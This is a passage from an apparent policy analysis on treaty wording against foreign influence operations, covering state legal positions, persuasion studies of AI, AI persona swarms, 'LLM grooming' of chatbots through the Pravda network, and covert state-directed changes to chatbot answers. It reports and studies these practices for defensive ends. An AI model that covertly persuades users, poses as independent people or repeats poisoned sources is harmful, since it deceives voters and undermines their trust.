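Governments that accept the principle disagree about whether lying to voters can violate it. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, compiled by a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects the positions that states published up to 2024. Several others appeared the following year, including *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025), from its foreign ministry, and a similarly titled paper by Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025). New Zealand also updated its 2020 statement, *The Application of International Law to State Activity in Cyberspace* (2025). The table's last column is an interpretation of these texts.

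| State | What it has said | Could persuasion alone be a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Austria (2024) | A disinformation campaign about corruption that brings down a government is a breach | Yes |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Misleading voters about the vote, candidates, polls or results may be a breach | Yes |
| Iran's armed forces (2020) | Manipulating public opinion just before an election may be a breach, and so may mass messages to voters | Yes |
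| Norway (2021) | Leaking hacked material to influence opinion unduly and alter a result is a breach; mere persuasion is not | Only with hacked material |
| Poland (2022) | A wide-scale, targeted disinformation campaign may be a breach, especially if it causes civil unrest | Possibly |
| Germany (2021) | Disinformation may be a breach if it incites violence that impedes an election | Only with severe effects |
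| New Zealand (2020, updated 2025) | Prolonged disinformation that significantly undermines a pandemic response might be a breach | Yes on health, unclear on elections |
| Thailand (2025) | Coercive operations that significantly impair its capacity to hold elections are a breach | Unclear |
| Colombia (2025) | Interference with electoral systems is a breach | Unclear |
| United Kingdom (2022) | Disrupting vote counts or voter registration could be a breach | Unclear |
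| China (2021) | No state shall intervene in others' rights to “survival, security and development” in cyberspace | Unclear |
| United States (2021) | Preventing an election or manipulating its results is a breach | Probably not |
| Denmark (2023) | Altering electronic ballots could be a breach; persuasion is not | Probably not |
| Canada (2022) | Disabling an election commission is a breach; persuasion and propaganda are not coercion | Probably not |
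| Czech Republic (2024) | Manipulating results through election systems is a breach; propaganda generally is not | No |

Austria and Norway both take a wide view, but only Austria's example depends on falsehood. It describes a campaign that spreads disinformation about a government's supposed corruption. Norway's example depends on stolen information, which may be entirely true. If a foreign power published real evidence of corruption that its hackers had stolen, Norway might find a breach, but Austria's example would not apply.

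Austria's example also fits poorly with its own definition of coercion as an effort to compel another state to change its behaviour. The state in the example intends only “to sow distrust within the population”, though the target state's government then resigns. Austria may think that the resignation is enough to make the operation coercive, or that anyone who sows so much distrust must be aiming for a resignation, but it doesn't say which.

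In a post about his article *Revisiting Coercion* (2023), the international lawyer Marko Milanovic similarly criticised Ireland for listing the serious compromise of national elections as a possible breach without explaining why it is coercive. The article distinguishes two kinds of coercion. In one, a state threatens or inflicts harm to extract a concession, as when it disables a gas pipeline until its neighbour gives way in energy talks. In the other, it makes no demand but takes away the victim's control over something, as when it wipes an electoral roll. Election interference fits the second kind much better, since the interfering state usually hopes nobody will notice.

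Britain has moved towards the second kind. In 2022 its attorney general said that an operation could be coercive even if nobody could identify a specific act that the victim had been forced to take or prevented from taking. But her election examples were all technical, and she described “influencing activities” as a routine part of international relations. Thailand goes further. It would look mainly at practical effects and could find coercion without a demonstrable motive or intention to compel, but it gives no example involving disinformation.

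The United States' 2021 statement condemns an operation that “manipulates another country's election results”, which could mean changing ballots or changing voters' minds. A year earlier a Pentagon lawyer had used the word “tampers”, which suggests changing ballots, and the United States calls the rule “relatively narrow”. Benincasa (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, nevertheless puts the United States in the middle of the range of national positions, along with Italy and the Netherlands.

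Benincasa also points out that, up to 2023, no state had directly alleged that a foreign disinformation operation broke international law. For example, when Barack Obama announced sanctions against Russia in December 2016 over its interference in the US election, he accused it of violating “established international norms of behavior” and did not mention non-intervention. Governments that hesitate to invoke the non-intervention rule in a case like that may not invoke a treaty clause that repeats it.

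Most of these positions come from Europe and its allies. A writer on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, found no consensus on whether or when election disinformation is coercive, and complained that states of the Global South were missing from the discussion. The 2024 position of the African Union, which has 55 members, therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. It defines coercion as a policy “designed to impose restraints on the will of a foreign State”. The victim need not lose all freedom of choice, and a failed attempt also counts. The position mentions instruments of information among the possible means of coercion, but leaves each case to be judged on its facts.

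China has published very little detail about its position. EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, says China accepts non-intervention in cyberspace but is reluctant to specify how the existing rules apply.

### Can deceiving voters coerce a state?

Independent lawyers have tried to settle what governments have left open. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of experts wrote at CCDCOE's invitation, states that the ban on intervention covers cyber operations. It defines coercion as an act designed to deprive a state of its freedom of choice, and distinguishes it from persuasion, criticism and propaganda. Several governments in the narrow group now use similar wording.

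The *Oxford Statement* on information operations, which another group of international lawyers issued in 2021, affirms that existing law, including non-intervention and human rights, already restricts what states may do with information. It supports the principle of legal limits but provides no test for when a deceptive campaign becomes coercive.

Other scholars would widen coercion to include deception. Michael Schmitt, who directed the Tallinn project, argued in 2018 that the Russian troll operation of 2016 was arguably coercive because it was covert. He reasoned that American voters, not knowing that a foreign power was manipulating them, could not properly evaluate what they read and so had less control over their government. *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention* argues more broadly that strategic deception subverts a state's free will, and points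 out that the law often regulates deception in other fields. On this view, people who vote because of a fraud have not really chosen, just as someone who signs a contract because of a fraud has not really agreed to it.

International law distinguishes fraud from coercion, which weakens the otherwise attractive comparison with fraud. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that another negotiating state has tricked into a treaty may ask to have its consent set aside, whereas a treaty obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force is void from the start. The convention's drafters would not have needed separate articles for the two wrongs if fraud were simply a kind of coercion.

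Ordinary persuasion is even harder to classify as coercion. A hacker who deletes the electoral roll takes away something voters need, whatever they believe, but an operator with a hundred fake accounts removes no candidates or opposing arguments, and voters can ignore the posts. *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace*, published by the Lieber Institute, a research centre at West Point, concludes that the use of bots to sway American opinion did not meet the traditional standard for coercion, because there was no ultimatum and nothing forced the US government to act.

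Schmitt could reply that voters cannot allow for a bias they don't know about. That is a good reason to object to the disguise, but it doesn't show that the voters lost their ability to choose. If changing a voter's mind were coercion, every foreign speech that persuaded a voter would be coercive, so only the lie or the disguise can make a campaign unlawful. A treaty could then prohibit the lie or the disguise directly, since calling it coercion mainly gives the accuser more to prove.

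The additional burden would be heavy. Denmark expects the operation to be designed to have a decisive impact, New Zealand requires an intention to deprive the state of control, and Romania and the Czech Republic want a causal link between the act and its effect on the state. New Zealand would sometimes infer the intention from the effects, but the effects of a social media campaign are usually the most disputed fact.

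A clause based on sovereignty would face a dispute about whether the rule exists, and would then have to extend it to cover fake personas, which damage no machines. Austria and Poland both describe sovereignty as having a lower threshold than non-intervention, which might make it seem easier to use. But Britain denies that sovereignty by itself prohibits any cyber operation. Thailand ties it mainly to harmful effects on computer systems and infrastructure, and New Zealand to significant harmful effects on another state's territory.

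### Behaviour instead of truth

A clause against deception about the source would avoid both the truth of the message and its effect on the voter:

*A State shall not hide or misrepresent its role in a message addressed to the public of another State in order to influence political debate there.*

The closest model is the EU's concept of foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI). Analysts in the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic service, study patterns of behaviour, coordination and intent rather than starting with whether a given post is false or illegal. They have built shared indicators and data formats so that governments can compare cases. The EU responds with public attribution, diplomacy and sometimes sanctions. Treaty drafters could use this tested way of describing operations without adopting the EU's list of adversaries.

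However, they could not simply prohibit FIMI. Most FIMI is legal, so a ban would go well beyond the EU's own law. The EU's definition also covers non-state actors and protects “democratic values and processes”. China would object to a treaty whose protection seemed to depend on how democratic the victim was. A neutral phrase such as “political debate” would also cover monarchies and one-party states, which have public debates that outsiders can manipulate.

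In the 2026 feasibility study, the Council of Europe's experts started from the EU's concept of information manipulation, which they treat as a method that “does not describe a category of content”. The practices they list include using fake accounts, coordinating amplification and hiding who sponsors a message. They add that coordination and persuasiveness don't make a message manipulative on their own. This limit matters because political parties and charities routinely coordinate and repeat their messages. A treaty should therefore concentrate on hidden sponsors and false identities.

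The study also helps explain why a coercion clause is not enough. The experts concluded that many practices commonly associated with FIMI may fall outside non-intervention as states now understand it. They cite the Doppelgänger operation, which copied real newspapers, as a textbook example of FIMI. A fake *Le Monde* article clearly deceives readers about who is addressing them, but it is much harder to identify anything it coerces France into doing.

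Drafters should not copy the study's wording, which the experts did not offer as legal definitions. Analysts can work with its ambiguities, but a government accused of a breach would exploit them. In one passage, the experts call the involvement of a foreign state a defining feature and then add “whether State or Non-State”, leaving it unclear whether a private company acting alone would count. They also write that FIMI operations are not a legitimate exercise of human rights, but later accept that information manipulation may involve lawful expression.

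National law offers some support for a test based on concealment. The Cambridge International Law Journal's *Strengthening International Norms on Cyber Election Interference* notes that international law doesn't explicitly define foreign interference, while the law governing Canada's intelligence service describes foreign-influenced activities as covert and deceptive. Canada doesn't regard propaganda as coercion, but its domestic law already treats secrecy as part of what makes foreign activity a threat.

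### Anonymous speech and hidden public relations

A rule against speakers hiding their identity alarms people who have good reasons to do so. An exile who criticises her government under a false name would not breach the clause, because it binds states and she is not acting for one. But her government could call her a foreign proxy and demand that a platform reveal her name. The clause should therefore require evidence of a state's role before anyone inquires into a speaker's identity, and anonymity should never count as that evidence.

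The Geneva Academy's *Impact of digital disinformation unpacked in new research brief series* describes a proposed technical compromise, “authentic pseudonyms”, which are meant to keep online interaction human-driven. They could remove many AI-generated personas without forcing dissidents to publish their names. But they would not show who employs a real person. The researchers at Dark Clark's fake institute were real people, and most troll farms employ real people too.

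Radio Free Europe is a harder case for Western governments. The CIA secretly financed the station's broadcasts to Eastern Europe from 1950 until the early 1970s, while the public was told that private American donations paid for it. Much of its news was more accurate than what its listeners could get at home. The falsehood clause would have allowed those broadcasts, but the deception clause would have prohibited them because the CIA concealed its role. After the secret came out, Congress began to fund the station openly and it stayed on air, which suggests that a government can often disclose its role and still keep its audience.

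Disclosing foreign funding is more dangerous for recipients who live under the government they criticise. If a foreign ministry had to name every newspaper it supports in a dictatorship, the police there could use the list to decide whom to arrest. A treaty could let governments publish the size and purpose of such programmes without naming the recipients. But readers of a particular newspaper would still not know who paid for it, and Russia would probably call the arrangement a loophole made for the West.

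The clause would also prohibit some ordinary public relations. Suppose a trade ministry pays an agency to place an article in a foreign newspaper under a local professor's name. The professor agrees with every word and the facts are right, but the ministry would still breach the clause by hiding its role. Governments do this often enough that many would be in violation soon after signing. Some countries already regulate the practice in domestic law. In the United States, the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 requires people who do political work for foreign clients to register and to label what they distribute.

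Drafters could narrow the clause to active impersonation:

*A State shall not address the public of another State under a false identity in order to influence political debate there.*

This version would cover invented journalists, cloned newspapers and the fake education authority in Peru, but not the professor. Violations would also be easier to prove, because an investigator can often show that a journalist doesn't exist without seeing any contract. But states could get around it by paying real people who don't disclose the money. It would not clearly cover the Emirati operator's ghostwritten testimony, for example, because the intended speakers were real. A duty to disclose a state's part in political messages would cover the testimony, but would need an exception for people whom disclosure would endanger.

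Neither version covers lies that a state tells openly, such as the fabricated claims about Maia Sandu that Russian outlets published under their own names. Moldova would consider this a serious gap, although its voters could tell that the outlets were Russian.

### Which test could rivals accept and prove?

States have not negotiated over these clauses, so the preferences in the second column below are partly inferences from earlier texts and positions. Every test requires proof that a state was behind the operation. The last column lists what else an accuser would have to show.

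| Test | Who leans towards it | Main obstacle to agreement | What else the accuser must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any knowing falsehood | Russia and China, in parts of their own proposals; Costa Rica in part | Western governments would not trust a body that rules on truth | That the message was false and the state knew it |
| False voting instructions | Costa Rica's position would include them | Few objections, but little coverage | That the instructions were wrong and the state knew it |
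| Coercion | Almost all states, as a principle | No agreement on whether deceiving voters is coercive | Intention, effects or both |
| Hidden or false source | The EU and the Council of Europe's experts | Intelligence services want to keep covert tools | That the state hid its role or used a false identity |

A general coercion clause would be the easiest to adopt, because the United States, China and Iran could all sign it while keeping their own interpretations. But that flexibility would make it nearly useless against influence operations. If Canada accused another state of manipulating voters, that state could cite Canada's own view that propaganda isn't coercion.

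A general falsehood clause might attract Russia and China, whose proposals already treat false information as a threat. Western governments would expect both countries to use it against foreign journalists, and would object that the state alleging falsehood would often be judging reports about itself. This fear partly explains the European preference for looking at behaviour.

Once the state's role is known, the deception clause requires the least proof from the accuser, because the posts themselves usually show what the audience was told. But the state's role is hardest to prove in deceptive operations, because the operators have worked to hide it, whereas a government making a coercive threat normally wants the victim to know who it is. The clause therefore offers much less against a well-hidden operation than against one that investigators have already traced.

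A ban on deception also has some diplomatic precedent, because the agreed UN reports already single out “covert” campaigns and Britain's attorney general used the same word for election operations. Russia and China would have to tolerate open foreign broadcasting, and the United States would have to give up some clandestine work. Both sides would be making real concessions, which would be difficult to justify at home.

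The most promising combination is a rule against false identities and a second rule against knowingly false voting instructions, which would apply to both open and covert speakers. Drafters should also state that nothing in the treaty limits the customary rule of non-intervention. Otherwise, a government could argue that the treaty had replaced the customary rule, or that any influence operation the treaty doesn't mention is lawful. With that statement included, Austria, which considers some disinformation coercive, and the Czech Republic, which disagrees, could both sign without changing their positions.

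## Decide whether the definition should mention AI

A rule against false identities applies equally to an AI persona and to a clerk using a made-up name. Drafters may still want to mention AI, because worry about AI is what brought many governments to the subject. They have four options:

- A technology-neutral ban: *A State shall not address the public of another State under a false identity in order to influence political debate there.*
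- AI as a required element: *A State shall not use an AI system to influence political debate in another State.*
- AI as an aggravating factor: the neutral ban, plus a sentence stating that *a breach is more serious if the State used an AI system to commit it.*
- A list of banned techniques, such as running networks of AI personas or faking a real person's voice.

### If the clause requires AI

Suppose an embassy writes a memo about fishing rights, translates it with AI and sends it to local newspapers on its own letterhead. This would breach the clause that applies only when a state uses AI. But a government could pay two hundred people to write fake local comments without AI, and that would not be a breach. Adding "under a false identity" would exempt the embassy, but the clause still wouldn't cover the fake comments.

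*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) describes DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet, as part of a Russian influence operation and its journalists as wholly fictional. Until 20 September 2023, the site's operators copied articles from other outlets, mainly The Gateway Pundit and RT, and often replaced the source's name with their own. After that date, they used an OpenAI model to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. A clause that covered only operations using AI would have applied to DC Weekly only from the switch onward, although its operators had been deceiving readers long before.

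Researchers could tell when the operators switched to AI because the operators accidentally published articles that still contained notes from the model, including one that named GPT-3. An accuser who had to prove the use of AI would often depend on mistakes like this.

Limiting the definition to operations that use AI has a diplomatic advantage. Governments would give up less by signing, because their intelligence services could keep their older methods. China's Global AI Governance Initiative also already opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion. But operators could comply by doing the visible work by hand, as Dark Clark's operators mostly did. AI use is also a poor marker of deception. Daepp et al. (2025) interviewed fact-checkers and officials in Taiwan, and political consultants and influencers in India, and found that deception was not the main reason people there used AI in propaganda.

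Treating AI as an aggravating factor would avoid some of these problems, because an accuser who failed to prove the use of AI could still prove the breach. In domestic criminal law, an aggravating factor can lengthen a sentence, but states don't receive sentences, and the damages they owe one another are meant to repair harm, not to punish. So the treaty would have to attach some other consequence to the use of AI, such as a shorter deadline for answering a complaint. Drafters would also have to explain why a campaign that uses AI is worse than the same campaign without it.

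### What AI adds to an operation

The clearest change is in volume, which AI apparently helped DC Weekly's operators to increase. Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. After it switched from copying articles to using AI, its daily output was 2.4 times that of its busier period before the switch, although they could not rule out that something else changed at the same time. They then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods. The AI-assisted articles were about as persuasive as the copied ones, and readers found the site equally credible.

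AI can also argue with each reader individually, which a newspaper cannot do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reported 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, the conversations moved them 9.4 points towards the position the model was assigned to argue, compared with a control group. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of one model's effect remained a month later.

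The experiment also showed that persuasive AI does not require a large company. The researchers trained a second model to choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as that of GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. A government could do the same on its own computers.

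*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled people in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. AI moved opinions on British policy 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the last experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

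Among participants whom the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI's advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of human length, sent at human speed.

Both sets of experiments suggest that AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information quickly. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average in the 2025 experiments. About 30 per cent of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations of model and method were inaccurate, against an average of 16 per cent, but telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A ban on personalised messages would therefore leave most of AI's persuasive effect in place, while a ban on unusually persuasive AI would cover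 messages that look much like well-informed arguments.

### From the laboratory to the public

People have to receive a message before they can accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction between receiving and accepting to chatbots. Laboratory participants are paid to receive the message, but the operator of a fake account has to find an audience. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) notes that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content from Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, and that the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout.

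In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much this matters for chatbots. They gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a custom-built chatbot and let them get used to it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the chatbot given to one group argued against each user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject arose naturally. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

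Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the effect on all three questions together was statistically significant.

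The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade because it brought up basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, 40 per cent of the people in its group never encountered the subject. Those who did changed their views only slightly, probably because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. Participants were somewhat more likely to call the covert chatbot biased, and less willing to keep using it.

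A determined state might achieve a larger effect than Velez and colleagues did. They changed only the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and their participants knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. They also point out that a small effect could matter in a close election. However, they chose an issue on which people should be fairly easy to persuade.

The evidence that AI makes operations larger is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them more effective. This weakens the case for treating AI as an aggravating factor. If the concern is size, a treaty could measure it directly by counting accounts or articles, and a campaign staffed by a thousand people would then also qualify as serious.

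### AI swarms and forged recordings

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared objectives while varying what they write, adapt in real time to how people respond, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. A swarm could make an opinion look popular by having thousands of agents express it while posing as independent people.

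Swarms are still mostly a prediction. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) finds no clear evidence that anyone is running fully autonomous swarms at scale, and predicts that teams of people and AI will come first. It describes four levels of automation: AI that helps people write, networks of AI personas that people direct, agents that adapt a campaign with less supervision, and swarms that revise their own goals. Most operations that AI companies have exposed are at the first two levels.

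The five-part definition works for research, but in a treaty each part would give a government a way to escape the ban. A state could have an officer approve each day's posts and argue that human oversight was more than minimal. Outside investigators could see the posts but usually not the agents' memory or instructions. A ban on “networks of AI-controlled accounts that pose as independent people” would be easier to apply, but the rule against false identities already covers such accounts.

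Naming swarms could still be useful if states renounced them before depending on them. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had used them widely, and the United States, Russia and China all joined. Early agreement may be harder for swarms, since US Special Operations Command has already asked for AI agents that could run influence campaigns at scale.

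Forged recordings of real people need separate wording more than swarms do. In March 2022 a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. If a state broadcaster showed such a video under its own name, it would not be using a false identity, so the general rule would not clearly apply. A separate clause could close this gap:

*A State shall not present to the public of another State, as genuine, words or images that it has falsely attributed to a real person or organisation.*

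This clause would cover an AI voice clone, a hired impressionist and a forged letter. It needs to include organisations because operators also imitate news outlets. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that a pro-Russian group experimented with AI while mimicking ABC and Politico. Labelled satire would stay lawful because nobody presents it as genuine. A denial alone would not prove that a recording or letter was fake.

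### Propaganda written for chatbots

The Pravda network is a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, argued in March 2025 that the network's purpose was to affect chatbots' answers rather than to target human readers, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025). Researchers call this “LLM grooming”, after the large language models behind chatbots. It could work if a chatbot finds the sites when it searches the web to answer a question, or if a developer includes them in the text used to train a model.

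NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, criticised NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers as repeating the claims even though they flagged them as disinformation. In the study's own test of four chatbots in April 2025, only 5 per cent of 416 answers supported false claims and 8 per cent cited Pravda sites. Nearly all the citations came in answers to very specific questions. The researchers blamed "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, but called their audit preliminary.

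Later audits produced very different figures, largely because their questions differed. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. Two models repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of their answers. The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a fake human-rights group founded by Prigozhin. According to Nilsson-Julien's *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026), 16.6 per cent of answers treated the group's material in a way that could serve its propaganda, while 52 per cent rejected or debunked the claims. None of these figures measures how often ordinary users receive such answers.

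Language also affects which sources AI assistants cite. Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four assistants around Latvia's 2026 election for *LLM grooming, measured*. The assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6 per cent of answers in Russian, but only 4.0 per cent of those in Latvian. The rate did not rise before the election, which suggests that the assistants' ordinary search methods mattered more than a special campaign. The study comes from a NATO-accredited centre, so a Russian delegate would dispute its list of hostile sources.

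It is even harder to show that propaganda has entered a model's training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab also got a Meta model to reproduce an RT article about Ukrainian biological laboratories almost word for word. But that model was too old to have been trained on most Pravda material, and it did not reproduce articles from a Doppelgänger site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Developers also filter what they take from the archive, so DFRLab's tests do not establish its prediction that the Pravda articles will "almost certainly" skew future answers.

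A clause against "using AI" would not clearly cover the Pravda network, because the network tries to influence AI systems rather than using them as a tool. The false-identity rule also has a gap, since a state could argue that it had addressed web crawlers and not "the public of another State". Adding "directly or through an AI system" after "address" would close that gap. Drafters should not prohibit all attempts to influence chatbots, because marketing firms openly sell this service and foreign ministries want chatbots to find their websites.

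### A government behind the chatbot

In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up “white genocide” in South Africa during conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. A government could secretly order a company to make a subtler change for users abroad. The false-identity rule would not clearly apply, because the chatbot would still operate under its own name.

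States can also shape models without giving orders. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues describe research by Waight and others that found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. Further training on this material made open-weight models more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. But a government that publishes a lot of propaganda at home has not necessarily tried to influence foreign chatbots, so a treaty should require a deliberate act:

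*A State shall not secretly direct the provider of an AI system to change its answers to the public of another State on political subjects.*

The word "secretly" would exclude published laws from the prohibition. Governments have openly set such requirements: since 2023 China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and in July 2025 the White House told federal agencies to buy only language models that met its standard of ideological neutrality. Western governments may object that people who use a Chinese model abroad don't know what Chinese law requires of it. A duty to tell foreign users about such requirements would answer that objection, and China might find it easier to accept than a ban.

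Independent auditors could look for secret changes by asking a chatbot the same questions every week, as Velez and colleagues suggest. This would show whether the answers had changed, but not whether a government had ordered the change.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI, but it would be hard to use as a model for a treaty. An accuser has to establish several elements together, and most of them would cause problems when one state accuses another.

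| Element | Problem in a treaty between states |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, puts into service or uses an AI system | The same campaign written by hand is lawful |
| The system uses “subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness”, or “purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques” | Political posts are rarely subliminal, and states disagree about what is manipulative; “deceptive” is more useful |
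| The objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially by impairing people's ability to make an informed decision | A state can reply that it gave voters more information |
| People take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Nobody can show how people would have voted without the campaign |
| The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | The Act's preamble mainly mentions health and financial interests, which fit a changed vote badly |

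The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU governments wanted to keep control of their own security services, but the same exclusion in a treaty would exempt many of the agencies most likely to run covert campaigns. The Act's enforcement powers would not carry over to a treaty either. European regulators can demand a company's documents and fine it up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but no regulator has comparable power over a foreign intelligence service.

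Drafters could still borrow “purposefully” from the article to exclude a chatbot that misleads people by accident, and “objective” to let an accuser rely on what the operators were trying to do. But a clause that combined these words with “deceptive” would be close to the false-identity rule, and it would not need to mention AI.

### A general rule with named examples

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty can combine a neutral rule with a list. It prohibits any toxic chemical intended for hostile use, so the ban covers a newly invented poison from the start. An annex names particular chemicals for closer inspection. In November 2019 the parties added the novichok nerve agents to the annex by consensus, although Russia and Britain still disagreed about who had used one in Salisbury the year before.

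An influence treaty could likewise prohibit false identities in general and name networks of AI personas as an example. The word "including" should introduce the example, so that nobody could argue that unlisted methods were allowed. Forged recordings and secretly directed chatbots would need separate clauses, because the general rule does not fully cover them. Governments could then tell their citizens that the treaty dealt with AI, and an accuser would seldom have to prove that anyone had used AI.

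The list of examples would need updating, and a consensus rule would let any party block an addition. Even when parties agree, an update can be slow. The novichok amendment came twenty months after the Salisbury attack, and AI developers can release several generations of models in that time.

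## Specify the state's role, its purpose and the threshold of harm

A rule that begins "A State shall not" clearly applies to ministries and embassies, but many people who run influence operations work for neither. A ban on false identities would achieve little if a government could avoid it by hiring a firm. Drafters have to specify whose conduct counts as the state's, whom the clause protects, and what intent and how much harm a breach requires.

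### Whose acts count as the state's

The general rules are in the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law. Four rules matter most for influence operations:

- Organs (Article 4): a state answers for its ministries, armed forces, police and intelligence services, and for its provinces and cities. Under a related article, it answers even for officials who disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity.
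- Delegated authority (Article 5): a state answers for a person or company that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a firm that runs a prison, when the firm uses that authority.
- Instruction or control (Article 8): a state answers for private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control.
- Later adoption (Article 11): a state answers for private conduct that it acknowledges and adopts as its own. After militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going, and the International Court of Justice treated it from then on as an act of the state.

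| Who writes the posts | Is the state responsible? | Main difficulty for an accuser |
|---|---|---|
| An official in a ministry | Yes, even if the official broke orders | Tracing the accounts to the ministry |
| A paid contractor | Yes, if the state ordered or controlled the deceptive campaign | A payment does not show what the state ordered |
| A patriotic volunteer | No, unless the state later adopts the campaign | Praise is not adoption |
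| An employee who does not know the client | Yes, if the state instructed or controlled the employer | Following the orders back through the employer |

The rule on organs might be broader than some governments would like, because it covers provincial governments. If Chinese provincial governments commissioned the comments about American electricity bills, China would be responsible even if nobody in Beijing knew. But the commission's commentary explains that state ownership alone does not make a company's acts the state's, so Russia could argue that the editors of a state broadcaster had acted on their own.

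Contractors' conduct is the hardest to attribute to a state. A firm needs no governmental authority to write posts, so Article 5 rarely applies, and the International Court of Justice reads the control test narrowly. In the Nicaragua case, the court held that American support for the contras did not make the United States responsible for their abuses of civilians, because responsibility required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but the court kept its own test in 2007.

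Suppose a ministry pays a firm to improve its country's image in Peru, and the firm creates a hundred fake Peruvian personas. The ministry can reply that it ordered publicity and knew nothing about them. The International Law Commission gives this defence some support, because it says in its commentary that a government which issues lawful instructions does not generally bear the risk that someone will carry them out unlawfully.

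Drafters could avoid much of this argument by making the state's own payment a breach. The court took a similar route in 1986, when it condemned the United States for supporting the contras without treating the contras' acts as American:

*A State shall not conduct, commission or knowingly finance an operation that addresses the public of another State under a false identity in order to influence political debate there.*

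An accuser would then have to show what the ministry paid for and what it knew, but not that it controlled the firm's daily work. The word "knowingly" protects a government whose grant to a charity ends up paying for fake accounts. It also gives ministries a reason not to ask their contractors questions, so drafters might add "or where it ought to have known".

Volunteers are harder to deal with. Jonathan Hall, Britain's Independent Reviewer of State Threats Legislation, notes in his 2025 report that American intelligence agencies have warned of people who are not under the Chinese Communist Party's direct supervision but may try to influence elections in ways they think Beijing would like. A government can encourage such people without instructing anyone. In 2017 Vladimir Putin compared hackers to artists and said that patriotic ones might join the fight against those who speak ill of Russia.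 He encouraged them but did not adopt any particular operation as Russia's own. Making states liable for the acts of every admirer abroad would be unfair and would invite rivals to stage operations in their name.

An employee's ignorance does not change the state's responsibility. If a state directed Dark Clark, the state would be responsible for what the unwitting researchers did on its behalf. One advantage of a treaty that binds only states is that no one has to decide how much a junior researcher should have guessed about the work.

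### A duty to stop operations at home

A treaty could also require governments to act against operations that they did not order:

*A State that knows of such an operation on its territory shall take reasonable steps to stop it.*

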